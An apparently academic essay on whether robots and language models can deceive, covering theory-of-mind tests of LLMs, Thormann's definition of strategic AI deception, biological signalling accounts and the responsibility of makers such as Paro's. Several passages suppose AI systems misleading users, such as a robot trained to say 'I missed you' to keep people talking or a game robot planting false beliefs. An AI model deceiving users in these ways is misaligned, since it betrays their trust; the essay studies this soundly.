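Researchers have mostly tested this with stories like Sally and Anne's. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kosinski tested GPT-4 on 40 false-belief tasks. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote new tasks for the study, so that the model could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Ullman had found that an earlier model, GPT-3.5, often failed if he changed a familiar task slightly. In the original task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate"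 and assumes that it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, the model did not change its answer.

Models from 2025 did better, but similar changes could still make them fail. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. All of them got full marks on Sally-Anne stories, and only Grok-3-mini lost marks on the harder version about what one character thinks another believes. The researchers then wrote new stories using Ullman's types of alteration. The models solved most of them, but on two types every score was zero except for GPT-5's half marks on one type.

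In one of these stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin moves it to a suitcase and leaves. In its reasoning, Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look for the flower on the chest. But the flower was on top of the chest rather than inside it, so Adu would presumably see that it was gone as soon as he came in.

De Haan and colleagues doubt that the models are matching stories to learned patterns, though that is what this looks like. They argue that recognising a famous task would not explain why the models also did well on stories about white lies, pretence and misunderstandings, and that the two difficult types require the reader to picture the scene. However, they think the models have become more reliable at finding the right answer, not that they have acquired a new form of reasoning about minds. *Understanding Large Language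 Models* also reports evidence that many errors on such tasks come from a poor grasp of the physical situation rather than a failure to represent beliefs. Whichever explanation is right, a robot will get its user's beliefs wrong if it misjudges what the user can see.

Another approach to the dispute is to ask how far the statistics of language could produce the right answers. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave 192 short passages to 41 models with downloadable weights. In each passage, one character puts an object somewhere and another character moves it, either in view of the first or not. The researchers compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the two locations as the next word.

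Only 14 of the models, or 34%, were reliably sensitive to what the character had seen. The best were right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for 613 human participants. Larger models tended to do better, and these were fairly small, so the scores are weak evidence of what the strongest current models can do. No model's probabilities fully accounted for the effect of a character's knowledge on human answers, which suggests that people used more than the language patterns these models had learned. But people and models were both more inclined to attribute a false belief when the passage ended with "John thinks" rather than "John looks in", and the statistics of language could account for the size of this bias in people.

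*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could act on their predictions about somebody else, rather than only answer questions about a story. In one game, the player is an employee who repeatedly chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a computer program that adapted to what the player seemed to expect. GPT-5 did about as well as the human players. GPT-4.1 did much worse, but it caught up when the researchers had it predict the employer's next move before choosing its own. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 outperformed people by adjusting how many steps ahead it reasoned to suit its opponent.

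These results are harder to attribute to memorised stories. The games are also closer to what a deceiver has to do, since the player gains by anticipating how an opponent will respond. But the opponents were algorithms, and a player could score well by predicting their choices without representing any beliefs. The guarding robot makes the same kind of prediction.

### Outdated beliefs and outdated photographs

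*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Zhu and colleagues, who trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of two small language models as they processed false-belief stories. The probes could identify what a character believed separately from what was true. This suggests that the models represent the two separately.

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) investigated what kind of mechanism language models use to track what someone believes, in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*. In one of their stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. The truck's owner then moves it to Juniper Lane, and the model has to say where Alice would go to find it. In a matching story that doesn't involve beliefs, someone photographs the truck before it moves, and the model has to say where the photograph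 shows it. A third version is a few lines of Python in which a variable either stores a separate copy of a list or points to the original, which then changes.

The researchers focused on attention heads, the components of a model that pass information between parts of a text. They took a head's output from one prompt, substituted it into the model's processing of another, and measured how much the answer shifted. In their main model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one group of heads registered whether a belief, photograph or variable was out of date, and a later group retrieved the answer. The pattern of effects across heads for beliefs correlated at 0.90 with the pattern for code and at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs.

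The researchers then adjusted 22 of the heads that were important for beliefs. An adjustment derived from the photograph stories changed the model's answers about beliefs slightly more than one derived from the belief stories. The adjustments carried over less well to the other tasks. On the code prompts, for instance, the adjustment derived from beliefs had 36% of the effect of the one derived from code. Parts of the analysis gave similar results in a second model, Gemma-2-27B-it.

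Brain imaging studies of people generally find a region that responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, which researchers often take as evidence of machinery dedicated to thinking about minds. Sahin and colleagues found no such machinery in the models, but they do not rule it out. They say their results leave open whether the models also reason about minds or only have a general way of noticing that a record is out of date.

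However, a deceiver may not need specialised machinery. It could represent Alice's false belief with components that it also uses for photographs, just as a person can use the same arithmetic to count coins and votes.

The more serious worry is that a system might treat Alice too much like a photograph, which stays fixed, when her beliefs could change if she gets a phone call, notices tyre tracks or suspects that the truck's owner is lying. Sahin and colleagues did not test characters who receive a series of new observations or messages. They cite a study by Sclar and colleagues that used stories varying in who entered, left, moved objects and talked to whom. GPT-4o was right only 9% of the time on stories selected to be difficult. GPT-4o is now an old model, but this is the right kind of test, and it is close to the one that Bennett's idea of a drill suggests.

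### Beliefs and desires for a thermostat

Even a model that represents a user's beliefs perfectly might not intend to change them. In *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Thormann tries to say what more it would need, without first settling whether language models have real beliefs and intentions. He introduces weaker versions of belief and desire, called g-beliefs and g-desires. A g-belief that p and a g-desire that q together cause behaviour that tends to bring about q if p is true. They must also be separable, so that the system would behave differently if one were sufficiently different and the other stayed the same. Finally, they must have this role because someone designed them for it or because it was useful in training or another selection process.

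A thermostat qualifies because it has one state for the current temperature and another for the target, and changing either can switch the heating on or off. A table does not qualify. Neither does an animal's alarm call that always triggers the same response, because the call's information about the predator cannot be separated from the urge to flee.

Thormann then rebuilds the traditional definition from these parts. A system strategically deceives someone if it meets three conditions:

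1. Its behaviour causes them to believe something false, or prevents them from coming to believe the truth.
2. The system g-believes that the thing is false.
3. The behaviour results from a g-desire that they believe it and a g-belief that behaving this way will make them do so.

The definition keeps both the success condition and a version of the intention condition. It excludes the thermostat and the guarding robot, since neither has a goal about anyone's beliefs. The persuading robot meets the definition if the child is fooled. Wagner and Arkin's hider arguably meets it too, because it stores its true location, has a target for what the seeker should expect, and chooses a signal for its predicted effect. If the hider gained by being found, its test for whether to deceive would fail and it would leave no false trail. Thormann accepts that a system could deceive strategically about a very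 limited range of things, such as the moves in one game.

Thormann contrasts his definition with ones that look only at behaviour. Suppose a language model has wrongly learned from internet forums that there is a seahorse emoji. It tells a user this and links to a forum post as proof. The user is convinced, and convincing users may even help the model get good feedback. Some behavioural definitions would count this as deceptive, but on his account the model is mistaken, because it g-believes what it says. A robot might also say "I missed you" only because people rated that reply highly in training. This would not be strategic deception unless the robot also had a g-desire for the user to believe it and a g-belief that it was untrue.

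Thormann thinks the evidence about language models is suggestive but incomplete. Probes can pick out activity that tracks whether a statement is true. Other work has found distinctive activity in models that have been told to lie, and replacing it with activity from honest answers made the models answer honestly. But he thinks nobody has adequately shown that models represent the effect of their own words on a listener's beliefs and choose the words because of it. He proposes training a probe to recognise when someone in a story acquires a false belief, then checking whether the same activity appears as the model finishes a deceptive answer. If disrupting that activity made the model worse at deceiving, this would be evidence that the activity plays the role his definition requires.

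Someone with a demanding account of intention could accept all this and still deny that the model intends anything, since even a thermostat has g-desires. Thormann says that real beliefs and intentions matter more in systems that have them. His definition is most useful for identifying where evidence is lacking. There is fairly good evidence that language models can track other people's beliefs, but much weaker evidence that they have goals about those beliefs and act on those goals.

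### From a text model to a robot

A robot run by a language model, with no hidden person choosing its words, has whatever ability to reason about beliefs the model has, but it may not be able to use that ability on the person in front of it. In the story tests, the model reads that Alice is out of sight, or that Jennifer has not heard about her friend's new hair colour. A robot in a living room has to work out from its cameras and microphones whether its user saw the toy go into the box, was looking the other way or heard about it from someone else. The stories that GPT-5 and Claude got wrong also depended on what someone could see, which is a reason to expect robots to make mistakes in this situation, although newer models may make fewer.

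Answering a question about a belief is also different from acting on the answer unprompted. Researchers have begun to study this difference in vision-language models, which process images as well as text. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) is about measuring whether such models turn their reasoning about beliefs into coordinated social action. *MindPower* (2025), a benchmark for agents with a simulated or physical body, includes tasks in which the agent has to correct a false belief. The agent must reason about what a human thinks from its own perspective, rather than from that of a character in a story.

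Correcting a false belief takes most of the same abilities as causing one. Both require the agent to represent what the person believes, notice how this differs from the truth and find an action that will change the belief. But the goals differ, and a robot that was good at correcting beliefs might never aim to make one false. The text studies do not test for that aim in a robot that deals with people. To test for it, researchers could let a language model control the robot in the hiding game, reward it only for keeping the box shut, and see whether it still tried to mislead the child when a padlock was available.

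A robot may also use a language model for conversation and separate, simpler software for movement. Suppose such a robot tells its user it is happy to see her while its tail wags in response to a touch sensor. The language model might represent how she will interpret the words, but the software that moves the tail would have no such representation, even if the wagging does more to convince her that the robot is happy.

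## Deception without an intention to deceive

Sharkey and Sharkey argue against the intention condition on the grounds that a patient who thinks Paro loves her is just as wrong if nobody meant her to think so, for example because its designers only wanted to entertain her. They suggest focusing less on the deceiver and more on the deceived person, who has a false belief about the robot because of how it looks and behaves.

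The philosopher Sissela Bok holds that a lie has to be intentional but a deception does not. In her view, someone who passes on false information in good faith, perhaps because they are misinformed, tired or delusional, has not lied but may still have deceived their listener.

Sharkey and Sharkey also give examples from nature and from dementia care. In polluted areas, most peppered moths are now black instead of speckled, which makes them harder for predators to see. Some carers give people with dementia baby dolls to prompt memories and conversation. The makers designed these dolls as children's toys, but many of the people who receive one come to believe it is a real baby. They try to feed it and may offer it their own bed for the night.

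The moth and the doll support different conclusions. Nobody intended the moth's colour, but it is not an accident, because black moths survived where predators overlooked them. The doll's makers gave it a baby's face to please children, and it was an accident that some adults took it for a baby. If the moth is deceptive, deception does not need an intention. If the doll is deceptive too, deception seems to need only a false belief and something that caused it.

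### Ordinary usage and honest mistakes

The philosopher Alfred Mele argued from ordinary usage that people can deceive without intending to. In "Unless I am deceived, I left my keys in my car", "deceived" just means mistaken. Mele cited the Oxford English Dictionary for a matching sense of the active verb, to cause someone to believe what is false. He once told his son, sincerely but wrongly, that the son's keys were on Mele's desk, and concluded that he had deceived him.

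The philosopher Krstić (2025), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, rejects both the argument and the example. He thinks the argument has a hidden premise, that deceiving is the same as causing a false belief. He rejects this premise because people also end up with false beliefs when they misread a sign or add up a bill wrongly. He also thinks everyday usage can't support the premise, since people use words like "lie" and "deceive" loosely. "Your smile is a lie" only means that the smile is fake, and someone who says "my memory deceived me" is talking about their memory as if it were another person.

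Even if Mele's sense of "deceive" is a good one, adopting it would not achieve much. The word would then mean what "mislead" already means, and Sorell and Draper could agree that Paro misleads some people without giving up their position.

The main objection to dropping the intention condition is that every accident or honest mistake that leaves someone with a false belief would count as deception. Krstić (2025), in *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception*, borrows an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin to distinguish accidents from mistakes. A man who means to shoot his own donkey shoots his neighbour's instead. It is a mistake if he thought the donkey was his, and an accident if his own donkey moved as he fired. Similarly, someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and tells you so misleads you by mistake. Someone who sends you a sad face instead of a smiling one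 because their finger slipped misleads you by accident.

Robots can unintentionally mislead people through what they say or how they look. A care robot with the wrong date in its memory may tell its owner that it is Tuesday when it is Wednesday, and one with a worn neck motor may hang its head and look sad. Under Sharkey and Sharkey's account, the drooping head seems to be a deception as soon as someone believes that the robot is unhappy. The traditional definition excludes this case because it requires an intention to deceive. Anyone who drops that requirement needs another way to exclude the case, or has to accept that a worn motor can make a robot deceptive.

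### Benefit to the sender

Biologists faced this problem first, because they wanted to say that animals deceive each other without having to credit them with intentions. Their standard example is the firefly. Males of the genus *Photinus* flash as they fly over a meadow, and a female on the ground flashes back. The male flies down and they mate. But females of another genus, *Photuris*, sometimes copy the *Photinus* female's reply and eat the males that come down.

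The philosopher Brian Skyrms analyses such cases by looking at how a signal changes probabilities. As Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, explain, he measures the information that a message m carries about a state of the world q as log₂(P(q|m)/P(q)). P(q) is the probability of q before the message, and P(q|m) is its probability afterwards. The result is positive if the message makes q more likely and negative if it makes q less likely. A signal carries misinformation if it makes the true state less likely or a false one more likely. On this account, a signal is deceptive if:

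1. It carries misinformation.
2. Signals of this type systematically benefit the sender.
3. They systematically harm the receiver.

The second condition, that the sender systematically gains from misinforming others, replaces the intention condition by ruling out accidents. A monkey that mistakes a bush for a leopard and gives the alarm misinforms the others, but monkeys do not systematically gain from such mistakes. If senders do gain, selection will tend to preserve the habit, so the misinformation is not a matter of chance. The *Photuris* flash meets all three conditions. It makes a male more confident that a mate is below, the predator gets a meal, and the male dies.

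*Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, an online essay, assigns probabilities to a simplified version of the case. Suppose a patch of forest contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing with probability 1/2. If only mates flash, a male that sees a flash can be certain that a mate is there. The first predator to copy the signal therefore causes a large error, because the male lowers his probability of a predator from 1/6 to 0 when one is in front of him.

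Over many generations, males may adjust. If both mates and predators flash, a flash rules out only an empty patch, and the correct probabilities are 2/3 for a mate and 1/3 for a predator. Skyrms's definition still counts the predator's flash as misinformation because it doubles the probability of a mate who is not there, even though it also doubles the probability of the predator that is there.

Don Fallis and Peter Lewis hold that a signal is deceptive only if it benefits the sender by making the receiver's probabilities less accurate. By this standard, the predator's flash is not deceptive once the males have adjusted, because it makes their probabilities more accurate. Fallis and Lewis accept this result, though they grant that the flash seems deceptive. In *Altruistic Deception*, Birch (2019) treats the result as an objection to their account, since biologists regard this kind of mimicry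 as a core example of deception.

A comment on the essay gives another reason for doubt. In its example, someone is looking for an object that is equally likely to be north, east, south or west. Two-thirds of witnesses are helpful, and the rest try to send people in the opposite direction. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says it is in the south. The seeker should now give south a probability of 2/3 and north 1/3. The probability given to the true location has risen from 1/4 to 1/3, but the seeker goes south, as the witness wanted.

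Whether the seeker has become more accurate also depends on the measure. The logarithmic score, which counts only the probability the seeker gives to the true direction, improves. But the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for all four directions, worsens from 0.75 to about 0.89. Birch points out that theorists have not agreed on which measure is correct.

Sender benefit is also hard to apply to robots. Paro gains nothing from a patient's affection, so the benefit would have to go to its maker or owner. If the robot calms the patient, it may not harm her. Artiga and Paternotte reject both the benefit and the harm conditions, partly because people tell white lies that help the listener and sometimes leave the liar worse off.

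### Strategic exploitation

Birch drops the conditions about who gains and who loses. On his account, a signal is biologically deceptive if:

1. It makes the receiver behave in a certain way.
2. The receiver responds like this because the response pays in some other situation, which the signal makes more likely from the receiver's standpoint, and not because it pays in the actual one.
3. The sender sends the signal as part of a strategy, meaning a pattern of behaviour that can pass down the generations.
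4. Selection has maintained the strategy at least partly because of the payoffs from the receiver's response in the actual situation.

Male fireflies fly down to a flash because doing so has led to mating. The predator exploits this, and her strategy has persisted because she eats the males it attracts. This is true even if the males have adjusted their expectations, so Birch can keep the standard example. His account excludes one-off slips because they are not part of a strategy.

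It also allows for deception that benefits the deceived. Adult pied babblers, birds of southern Africa, make a purring call when they feed their chicks, and the chicks learn to associate it with food. In the days after the chicks leave the nest, adults sometimes make the same call just after an alarm, when they have no food. The chicks move towards them and away from the predator. Birch considers this deceptive because the chicks respond to the call as a sign of food. A robot could similarly deceive a patient even if the deception benefited her.

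### Misleading as a function

Artiga and Paternotte define deception in terms of function, which is the past effect that explains why selection favoured a trait. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is pumping, because only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. A trait or behaviour is deceptive if it has the function of causing a misinformative state and succeeds in causing one. Philosophers call this functional deception. The *Photuris* flash qualifies because predators that misled males in this way ate more. A mistaken alarm call does not, because alarm calls exist as a result of the times when they were accurate.

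Krstić applies the same idea to people. He distinguishes a behaviour's function from its result, the further benefit that performing the function brings. The function of the *Photuris* flash is to mislead males, and the result is food. If the firefly wants anything, she wants the food, and she does not know that she gets it by misleading anyone.

Krstić thinks people are sometimes in the same position. Women in Renaissance Venice used an extract of the belladonna plant to dilate their pupils because it made them look more beautiful. According to research he cites, pupils dilate most when people look at someone they find sexually stimulating. He argues that the women looked more attractive because their pupils gave a false impression of arousal. The women did not know they were giving this impression, so they could not have intended to, but he concludes that they were engaging in deception.

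The belladonna example depends heavily on how men reacted to large pupils. If they simply liked them, without forming any impression of what the woman felt, nobody was misled. Krstić also considers the objection that his argument is circular, because he uses the belladonna case to support the functional account and the functional account to show that the case was deceptive. He replies that Skyrms's and Birch's accounts would also classify the case as deceptive, and that it has close parallels in animals.

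That reply may not persuade a defender of the intention condition. Birch describes biological deception as a term of art, and says it matters little whether it fits everyday intuitions. Biologists also call it altruism when a diseased ant leaves its colony to die alone, although the ant is not acting out of concern for the others. Someone could accept that fireflies deceive in the biologists' sense and still think deception between people requires an intention to deceive.

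Artiga and Paternotte prefer a single account of deception, partly because it can be hard to tell whether a monkey intended to mislead another. If they are right, the first premise of the intention argument is false. If the defender of the intention condition is right, the argument may still succeed, but it shows only that present-day robots cannot deceive as people do, and they might still deceive as fireflies do.

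Birch has a different worry about the functional account. Suppose an animal has only one alarm call for both snakes and eagles. When a snake is near, the call also makes an eagle seem more likely, which is misinformation by Skyrms's definition. If the call's function is to produce this state in its hearers, the functional account would make it deceptive, although the caller is doing its best with the only call it has.

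Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, respond by tightening their definition. A trait is now deceptive if its function is to cause a false representation by partially copying something else. The *Photuris* flash partially copies a *Photinus* female's flash and makes the male represent a mate where there is none. The ambiguous alarm call only leaves its hearers without part of the truth. Artiga and Paternotte say the same of monarch and viceroy butterflies, which look alike and both taste unpleasant. Sharkey and Sharkey, who describe the viceroy as palatable, use it as an example of deception.

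### How a robot's features could get this function

Artiga, Paternotte and Krstić developed these accounts for people and other living things, and the conclusions reached by extending the accounts to robots are not theirs.

The functional account adds something new about robots only if their features can acquire the function of misleading without anyone intending it. Artiga and Paternotte do discuss artefacts, but the functions they describe still depend on intentions. A screwdriver is for driving screws because someone intended people to use it that way, even if nobody ever does. By the same reasoning, a robot's cry is for misleading if its designer meant it to mislead, which still requires an intention, though the designer's rather than the robot's.

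Selection might make deception possible without an intention to deceive. Krstić follows the philosopher Justin Garson in holding that functions can come from natural selection or a comparable process. Garson's theory even covers connections between brain cells, which do not reproduce but can outlast neighbouring connections. Something similar happens when a company keeps the features customers respond to, when buyers keep one model in production and not another, or when a robot repeats what has worked before.

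The guarding robot from the hiding game learns in this way. It puts the toy in the box and looks at the shelf because children in earlier games left the box shut after it made these movements. They left it shut because they thought it was empty. The function of the movements is therefore to mislead, which keeps the box shut. The robot has no goal about what the child believes, so it fails the intention condition, but it is functionally deceptive if it fools her. Like the *Photuris* female, it succeeds without representing why its behavior works. A padlock would also keep the box shut, but without misleading anyone, so misleading would not be its function.

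The function of Paro's cries is harder to identify. Paro adjusts to what its user seems to like, so stroking may reinforce some of its behaviour. One patient might stroke it after a particular cry because she thinks it is pleased to see her. The robot would then repeat that cry because the cry misled her. Another patient might stroke it after the same cry because she likes the sound, or because Paro's presence makes her feel less alone. She may also believe that Paro is fond of her, but this belief does not explain why the cry persists, just as the thumping of a heart does not explain why we have hearts. The same cry could therefore be functionally deceptive with the first patient but not with the second.

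Paro also has cries that it did not learn from its users. Seven generations came before the one that reached the market, so its designers had many chances to select among its features. Artiga and Paternotte think that fairly recent selection is enough to give a feature a function. But we cannot tell from the number of generations why the designers kept the cries. They could have kept them because they were soothing or seal-like.

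Sales figures would not settle this question either. Suppose that a robot cat with a simulated heartbeat outsells an otherwise identical cat without one. Buyers may prefer the heartbeat because it makes the cat seem alive or because the rhythm is soothing, like a ticking clock. Researchers could compare how the heartbeat affects people who have false beliefs about the cat and people who do not. If it calmed both groups equally, it probably would not work by misleading them. If it calmed only the people with false beliefs, and this effect kept the heartbeat in production, there would be a better case that its function is to mislead.

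The robot that averts its eyes while its camera records is the easiest of these cases to imagine as functional deception. Its averted gaze partly imitates a person looking away, and it can lead someone to believe falsely that nothing is watching them. This goes beyond hiding part of the truth, so it could satisfy Artiga and Paternotte's stricter definition. Suppose the company tries several patterns of eye movement and keeps this one because it produces the most candid recordings. If people are candid because they think the robot is not watching, the function of the eye movements is to mislead, even if nobody at the company knows why they work. But if the company keeps the pattern because people dislike being stared at, any false belief about the camera is a side effect.

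Training a language model is a selection process too. A robot may say "I missed you" because its model received high ratings for such replies. Whether the reply is functionally deceptive depends on why raters favored it, regardless of what the robot intends. If the raters knew that the model had not missed them and thought the reply was friendly, its function is not to mislead. But if a company trains the model to keep people talking, and people talk longer when they believe the robot missed them, the reply could acquire the function of misleading them without the model or the company intending it.

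Even the baby dolls could acquire the function of misleading. Krstić holds that functions depend on context, so that playing dead has the function of misleading when someone faces a bear but not when they are acting in a play. A doll in a toy shop does not have that function for adults. But if a care home tries several dolls and keeps reordering the one that residents most readily take for a baby, because it calms them best, misleading may become the doll's function there.

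### When everyone knows the signal is artificial

The case of fireflies that have adjusted to predators is also relevant to whether a robot can deceive people who know it is a machine. According to *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett derive a signal's meaning from the situations in which sender and receiver have a common interest. A male firefly and a potential mate both gain if the flash means that a mate is present, so the flash still means this when a predator sends it, and is then false.

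Another comment on the essay shows how a lie can work even if everyone knows that there are liars. Suppose that 98% of people always tell the truth, half of them good and half evil, and the other 2% are evil liars. You ask a stranger whether they are good, and they say yes. You should now be about 96% confident that they are, which helps the liars even though you took them into account.

However, a male firefly cannot tell which flashes come from predators, while Paro's user may know that all of its cries come from software. If she concludes that none of them expresses a feeling, they do not give her a false belief about its feelings, so neither the functional account nor the traditional definition would count them as deceiving her. Sharkey and Sharkey accept that the audience at a robot show may know the robot's apparent feelings are a trick and enjoy working out how it is done. They think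 this is less likely if the audience is naive or very young, or has cognitive limitations.

A person can know that a robot is artificial without knowing which of its signals to believe. If Paro turns towards its user when she speaks, she may infer that it has detected her voice, and she will probably be right. If it then cries out and she infers that it is glad to hear her, she will be wrong if it feels nothing. Krstić makes a related point about job interviews, where the interviewers know that candidates are performing but can still form a false impression of them.

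When the robot averts its eyes, knowing about the camera is more useful than knowing that the robot is artificial. A visitor who knows only that it is a robot might feel unobserved when it looks away, but an owner who has read that the camera keeps recording will not.

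## Makers and operators who deceive through a robot

A company could keep the averted gaze without knowing why it produces such candid recordings, or it could choose the gaze so that people would think nothing was watching them. In the second case, the company would intend the false belief, and the robot would not need any intention of its own. Someone who defends the intention condition can therefore say that the company deceives people but the robot does not. The robot would be like the packed bag in Kant's example, which can mislead people who see it although only the packer intends to mislead them.

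Danaher expects that we can often trace a robot's ulterior ends to its designers and manufacturers. He suggests asking whose motives a robot's signals really serve, which he calls the Cyrano de Bergerac question after Edmond Rostand's play. In the play, Cyrano loves Roxane but helps Christian, a more attractive younger colleague, to court her by writing his letters and telling him what to do. Roxane finds out too late that the man she fell in love with does not really exist.

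The comparison does not settle who deceives. Christian knows about the scheme and wants Roxane to believe that he wrote the letters, so he deceives her too, whereas a robot that plays back a company's words need not know or want anything. Roxane is also right that somebody loves her, but if a company has its robot say "I missed you", there may be nobody who missed the user.

A maker can have a profit motive without intending to deceive. Almost every robot on sale is meant to make money for its maker, including those that deceive no one. We can use the answer to Danaher's question to decide where to look for an intention to deceive, but we need other evidence to show that there is one.

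### Wanting, foreseeing and overlooking a false belief

Sorell and Draper's requirement that deception involve an intentionally produced false belief comes from their commentary on a set of British principles for robotics. Under one principle, designers should not make robots "in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users" and should make the robots' machine nature transparent. Sharkey and Sharkey report that Sorell and Draper think deception in robotics is wrong only if the deceiver wants to manipulate someone for the deceiver's own benefit. A maker could intentionally produce a false belief without meeting this further condition.

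Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2015), in *Developing Automated Deceptions and the Impact on Trust*, ask when a developer may be deceptive in making a computer artefact, and whether developers use deception to gain our trust. Sharkey and Sharkey quote them as being mainly interested in "an intentional, successful attempt by developers to deceive users", which combines the intention and success conditions and applies both to the developer. But they also quote a looser description, in which a machine's behaviour involves deception if it leads someone "to believe or behave as if the machine is human" or some other living thing. This leaves out intention, and perhaps false belief too, since people sometimes thank a machine out of habit without believing it is human.

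To see what a maker has to intend, suppose a company sells a robot dog that whimpers when its owner picks up her keys. Some owners wrongly believe that the dog is sad to see them go.

The company may want owners to believe that the robot dog is sad. Perhaps it added the whimper because it found that owners who believe this keep paying for their subscriptions. In that case it meets the intention condition, even though it cares about the money and not the belief. Similarly, a burglar who breaks a window to get in intends to break it, although he would have preferred an open door. The company doesn't need to meet its customers to deceive them, just as an author can deceive readers he has never met.

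Makers have reasons to want users to hold false beliefs about their robots. Sætra (2021), in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, cites research in which people playing prisoner's dilemma games cooperated more with machines that hid their nature. He also cites work in which people engaged more with a robot, and treated it more like a person, when it cheated in a game. These findings show what a company could gain from a user's false belief, but not that any particular company has tried to create one.

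The company must also know or believe that the dog is not sad. Sharkey and Sharkey mention advertising that claimed a small toy robot, Cozmo, had "real emotions". If the person who wrote this believed it, they were mistaken but did not deceive anyone in the traditional sense. If they knew it was untrue and meant customers to believe it, they lied and deceived any customer who was convinced.

Or the company may foresee the belief without aiming at it. Suppose it added the whimper to remind owners to charge the dog, learned from testers that some people took the sound for sadness, and sold the dog anyway. The philosopher Andreas Matthias, whom Sharkey and Sharkey cite, describes such deception as "foreseen but not intended". Sharkey and Sharkey apply the idea to a robot pet whose makers want only to amuse and educate a child but should expect some children to think it is alive.

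On the traditional definition, this company does not deceive its customers, though it may be careless or callous. It foresees their mistake but does not intend it, just as a dentist knows that drilling will hurt but does not drill in order to hurt the patient. The company's plan does not depend on the mistake, since the whimper would remind owners about the charger just as well if they all understood that it was a recording.

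A company can easily go from foreseeing that owners will be misled to intending it, without changing the robot. If it learns that the owners who misunderstand the whimper are its most loyal customers, it might delete the manual's explanation of the sound. It would then be acting to keep people from giving up a false belief, which counts as deception under the amended version of the traditional definition.

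In *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, Babel, Saunderson and Rismani argue that designers often treat humanlike features as decoration and ignore their effect on users, which they call a "sin of omission". They count humanlike design as deception, intentional or not, once the system is presented as humanlike or as having agency or a self. But they also define deception as a "deliberate act" to change someone's beliefs towards something known to be untrue, which doesn't cover a designer who gives a robot a smile because it looks nice. To count unintentional design as deception, they need a definition that doesn't require intention, like the one Sharkey and Sharkey use.

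Finally, the company may neither want nor foresee the user's false belief, as with the makers of the baby dolls that some people with dementia take for real babies. A company cannot intend to cause a belief it has not thought of. Sharkey and Sharkey would still hold developers and sellers partly responsible for a harmful deception they should have foreseen, but failing to foresee it is negligence, and a negligent person may not intend to deceive anyone.

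A company is unlikely to remain in this position for long, because it will learn what customers believe about the dog after reading a few hundred of their letters. Paro's makers probably know, after its many years of use in care homes, that some patients think it has feelings. If they only wanted to comfort patients, they foresee this belief but do not intend it. A therapist who tells a patient that Paro wanted to see her may well intend it, so the therapist, rather than the maker, could be the one deceiving her.

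### Whether the robot deceives as well

According to Sætra, a robot can be a tool of deception but cannot itself deceive. He compares robots to "advanced costumes worn by a designer in a masquerade". He draws on Thomas Hobbes's idea that a natural person is always the author of what an artificial person does. The author of a robot's acts may be the producer, the distributor or the owner who puts it to use. Sætra holds them responsible even for acts that nobody could have predicted, because they chose to make an unpredictable machine.

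Sætra counts any action that succeeds in misleading someone as deception, whether or not it was intended, and thinks we should concentrate on the person misled. His reason for denying that robots deceive is that they cannot own their actions. This is a good reason not to blame a robot, but it does not show that the robot did not deceive. If a dog bites a visitor, the owner may be responsible, but the dog still bit the visitor. Sætra himself writes that many primates have evolved the capacity to deceive, and we do not usually hold baboons responsible for what they do.

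Sharkey and Sharkey also think that only people can be responsible. They object to Ronald Arkin's claim that his robots deceived an observer about their route, because a programmer had written the deceptive behaviour by hand. They say much the same about an experiment by Dario Floreano and colleagues, in which robots evolved the ability to send deceptive signals to one another. People had designed the situation and the measure of success that drove the evolution.

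But the two experiments differ in what the people intended. Arkin's team chose the false trail and wanted it to mislead. Floreano's team set up conditions in which false signals could be advantageous, without programming any of them. Anyone who says that the intention behind a robot's deception always belongs to a person would have to find someone who intended those signals, and setting up an experiment to see what evolves is not the same as intending each result. If nobody intended them, anyone who holds that deception requires intention has to say that there was no deception. Others could still call the signals deceptive because of their function.

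A person's intention to deceive does not rule out the robot having one too. A salesman who lies because his manager told him to is still lying. If a company told the persuading robot from the hiding game to keep children out of the box, and the robot worked out how to give a child a false belief, both the company and the robot might deceive her. Paro and the robot dog have no comparable goal, so in their case only a person could meet the condition.

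Danaher thinks that a companion robot that shares experiences with its user and shows affection can have what the philosopher Avishai Margalit calls a thick relation with the user, like those between friends or relatives. Such a relation can be betrayed. Betrayal typically involves a third party, which here may be the manufacturer that receives the robot's recordings. Manufacturers could argue that the robot owes its loyalty to them and may therefore deceive users on their behalf. Danaher rejects this argument because the user shares a life with the robot, while the manufacturer is an outsider.

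The view that the robot betrays its user to the company relies on his claim that consistent behaviour is enough to make a robot a real friend. Anyone who doubts this claim can describe the same events as a company using the robot's camera to spy on a customer, rather than as betrayal by a friend.

### Hidden operators

Sometimes a person secretly controls the robot, which makes Sætra's costume almost literal. Researchers call this the Wizard of Oz method, after the man behind the curtain. An operator in another room chooses what the robot says or does while the participant thinks it is acting by itself. This lets researchers study how people would react to abilities that robots do not have yet. They usually tell participants about the deception afterwards.

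Cameron, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Social Triad model of Human-Robot Interaction*, mention this method as one way a "deployer" determines a robot's behaviour. The deployer is whoever the user believes is responsible for the encounter, such as a researcher or a manager who brings a robot into the workplace. Cameron and colleagues suggest that when a robot apologises or seems kind, the user may be trusting the deployer rather than the robot. This would help explain why some people respond to a robot's apology even though they do not think robots can be benevolent.

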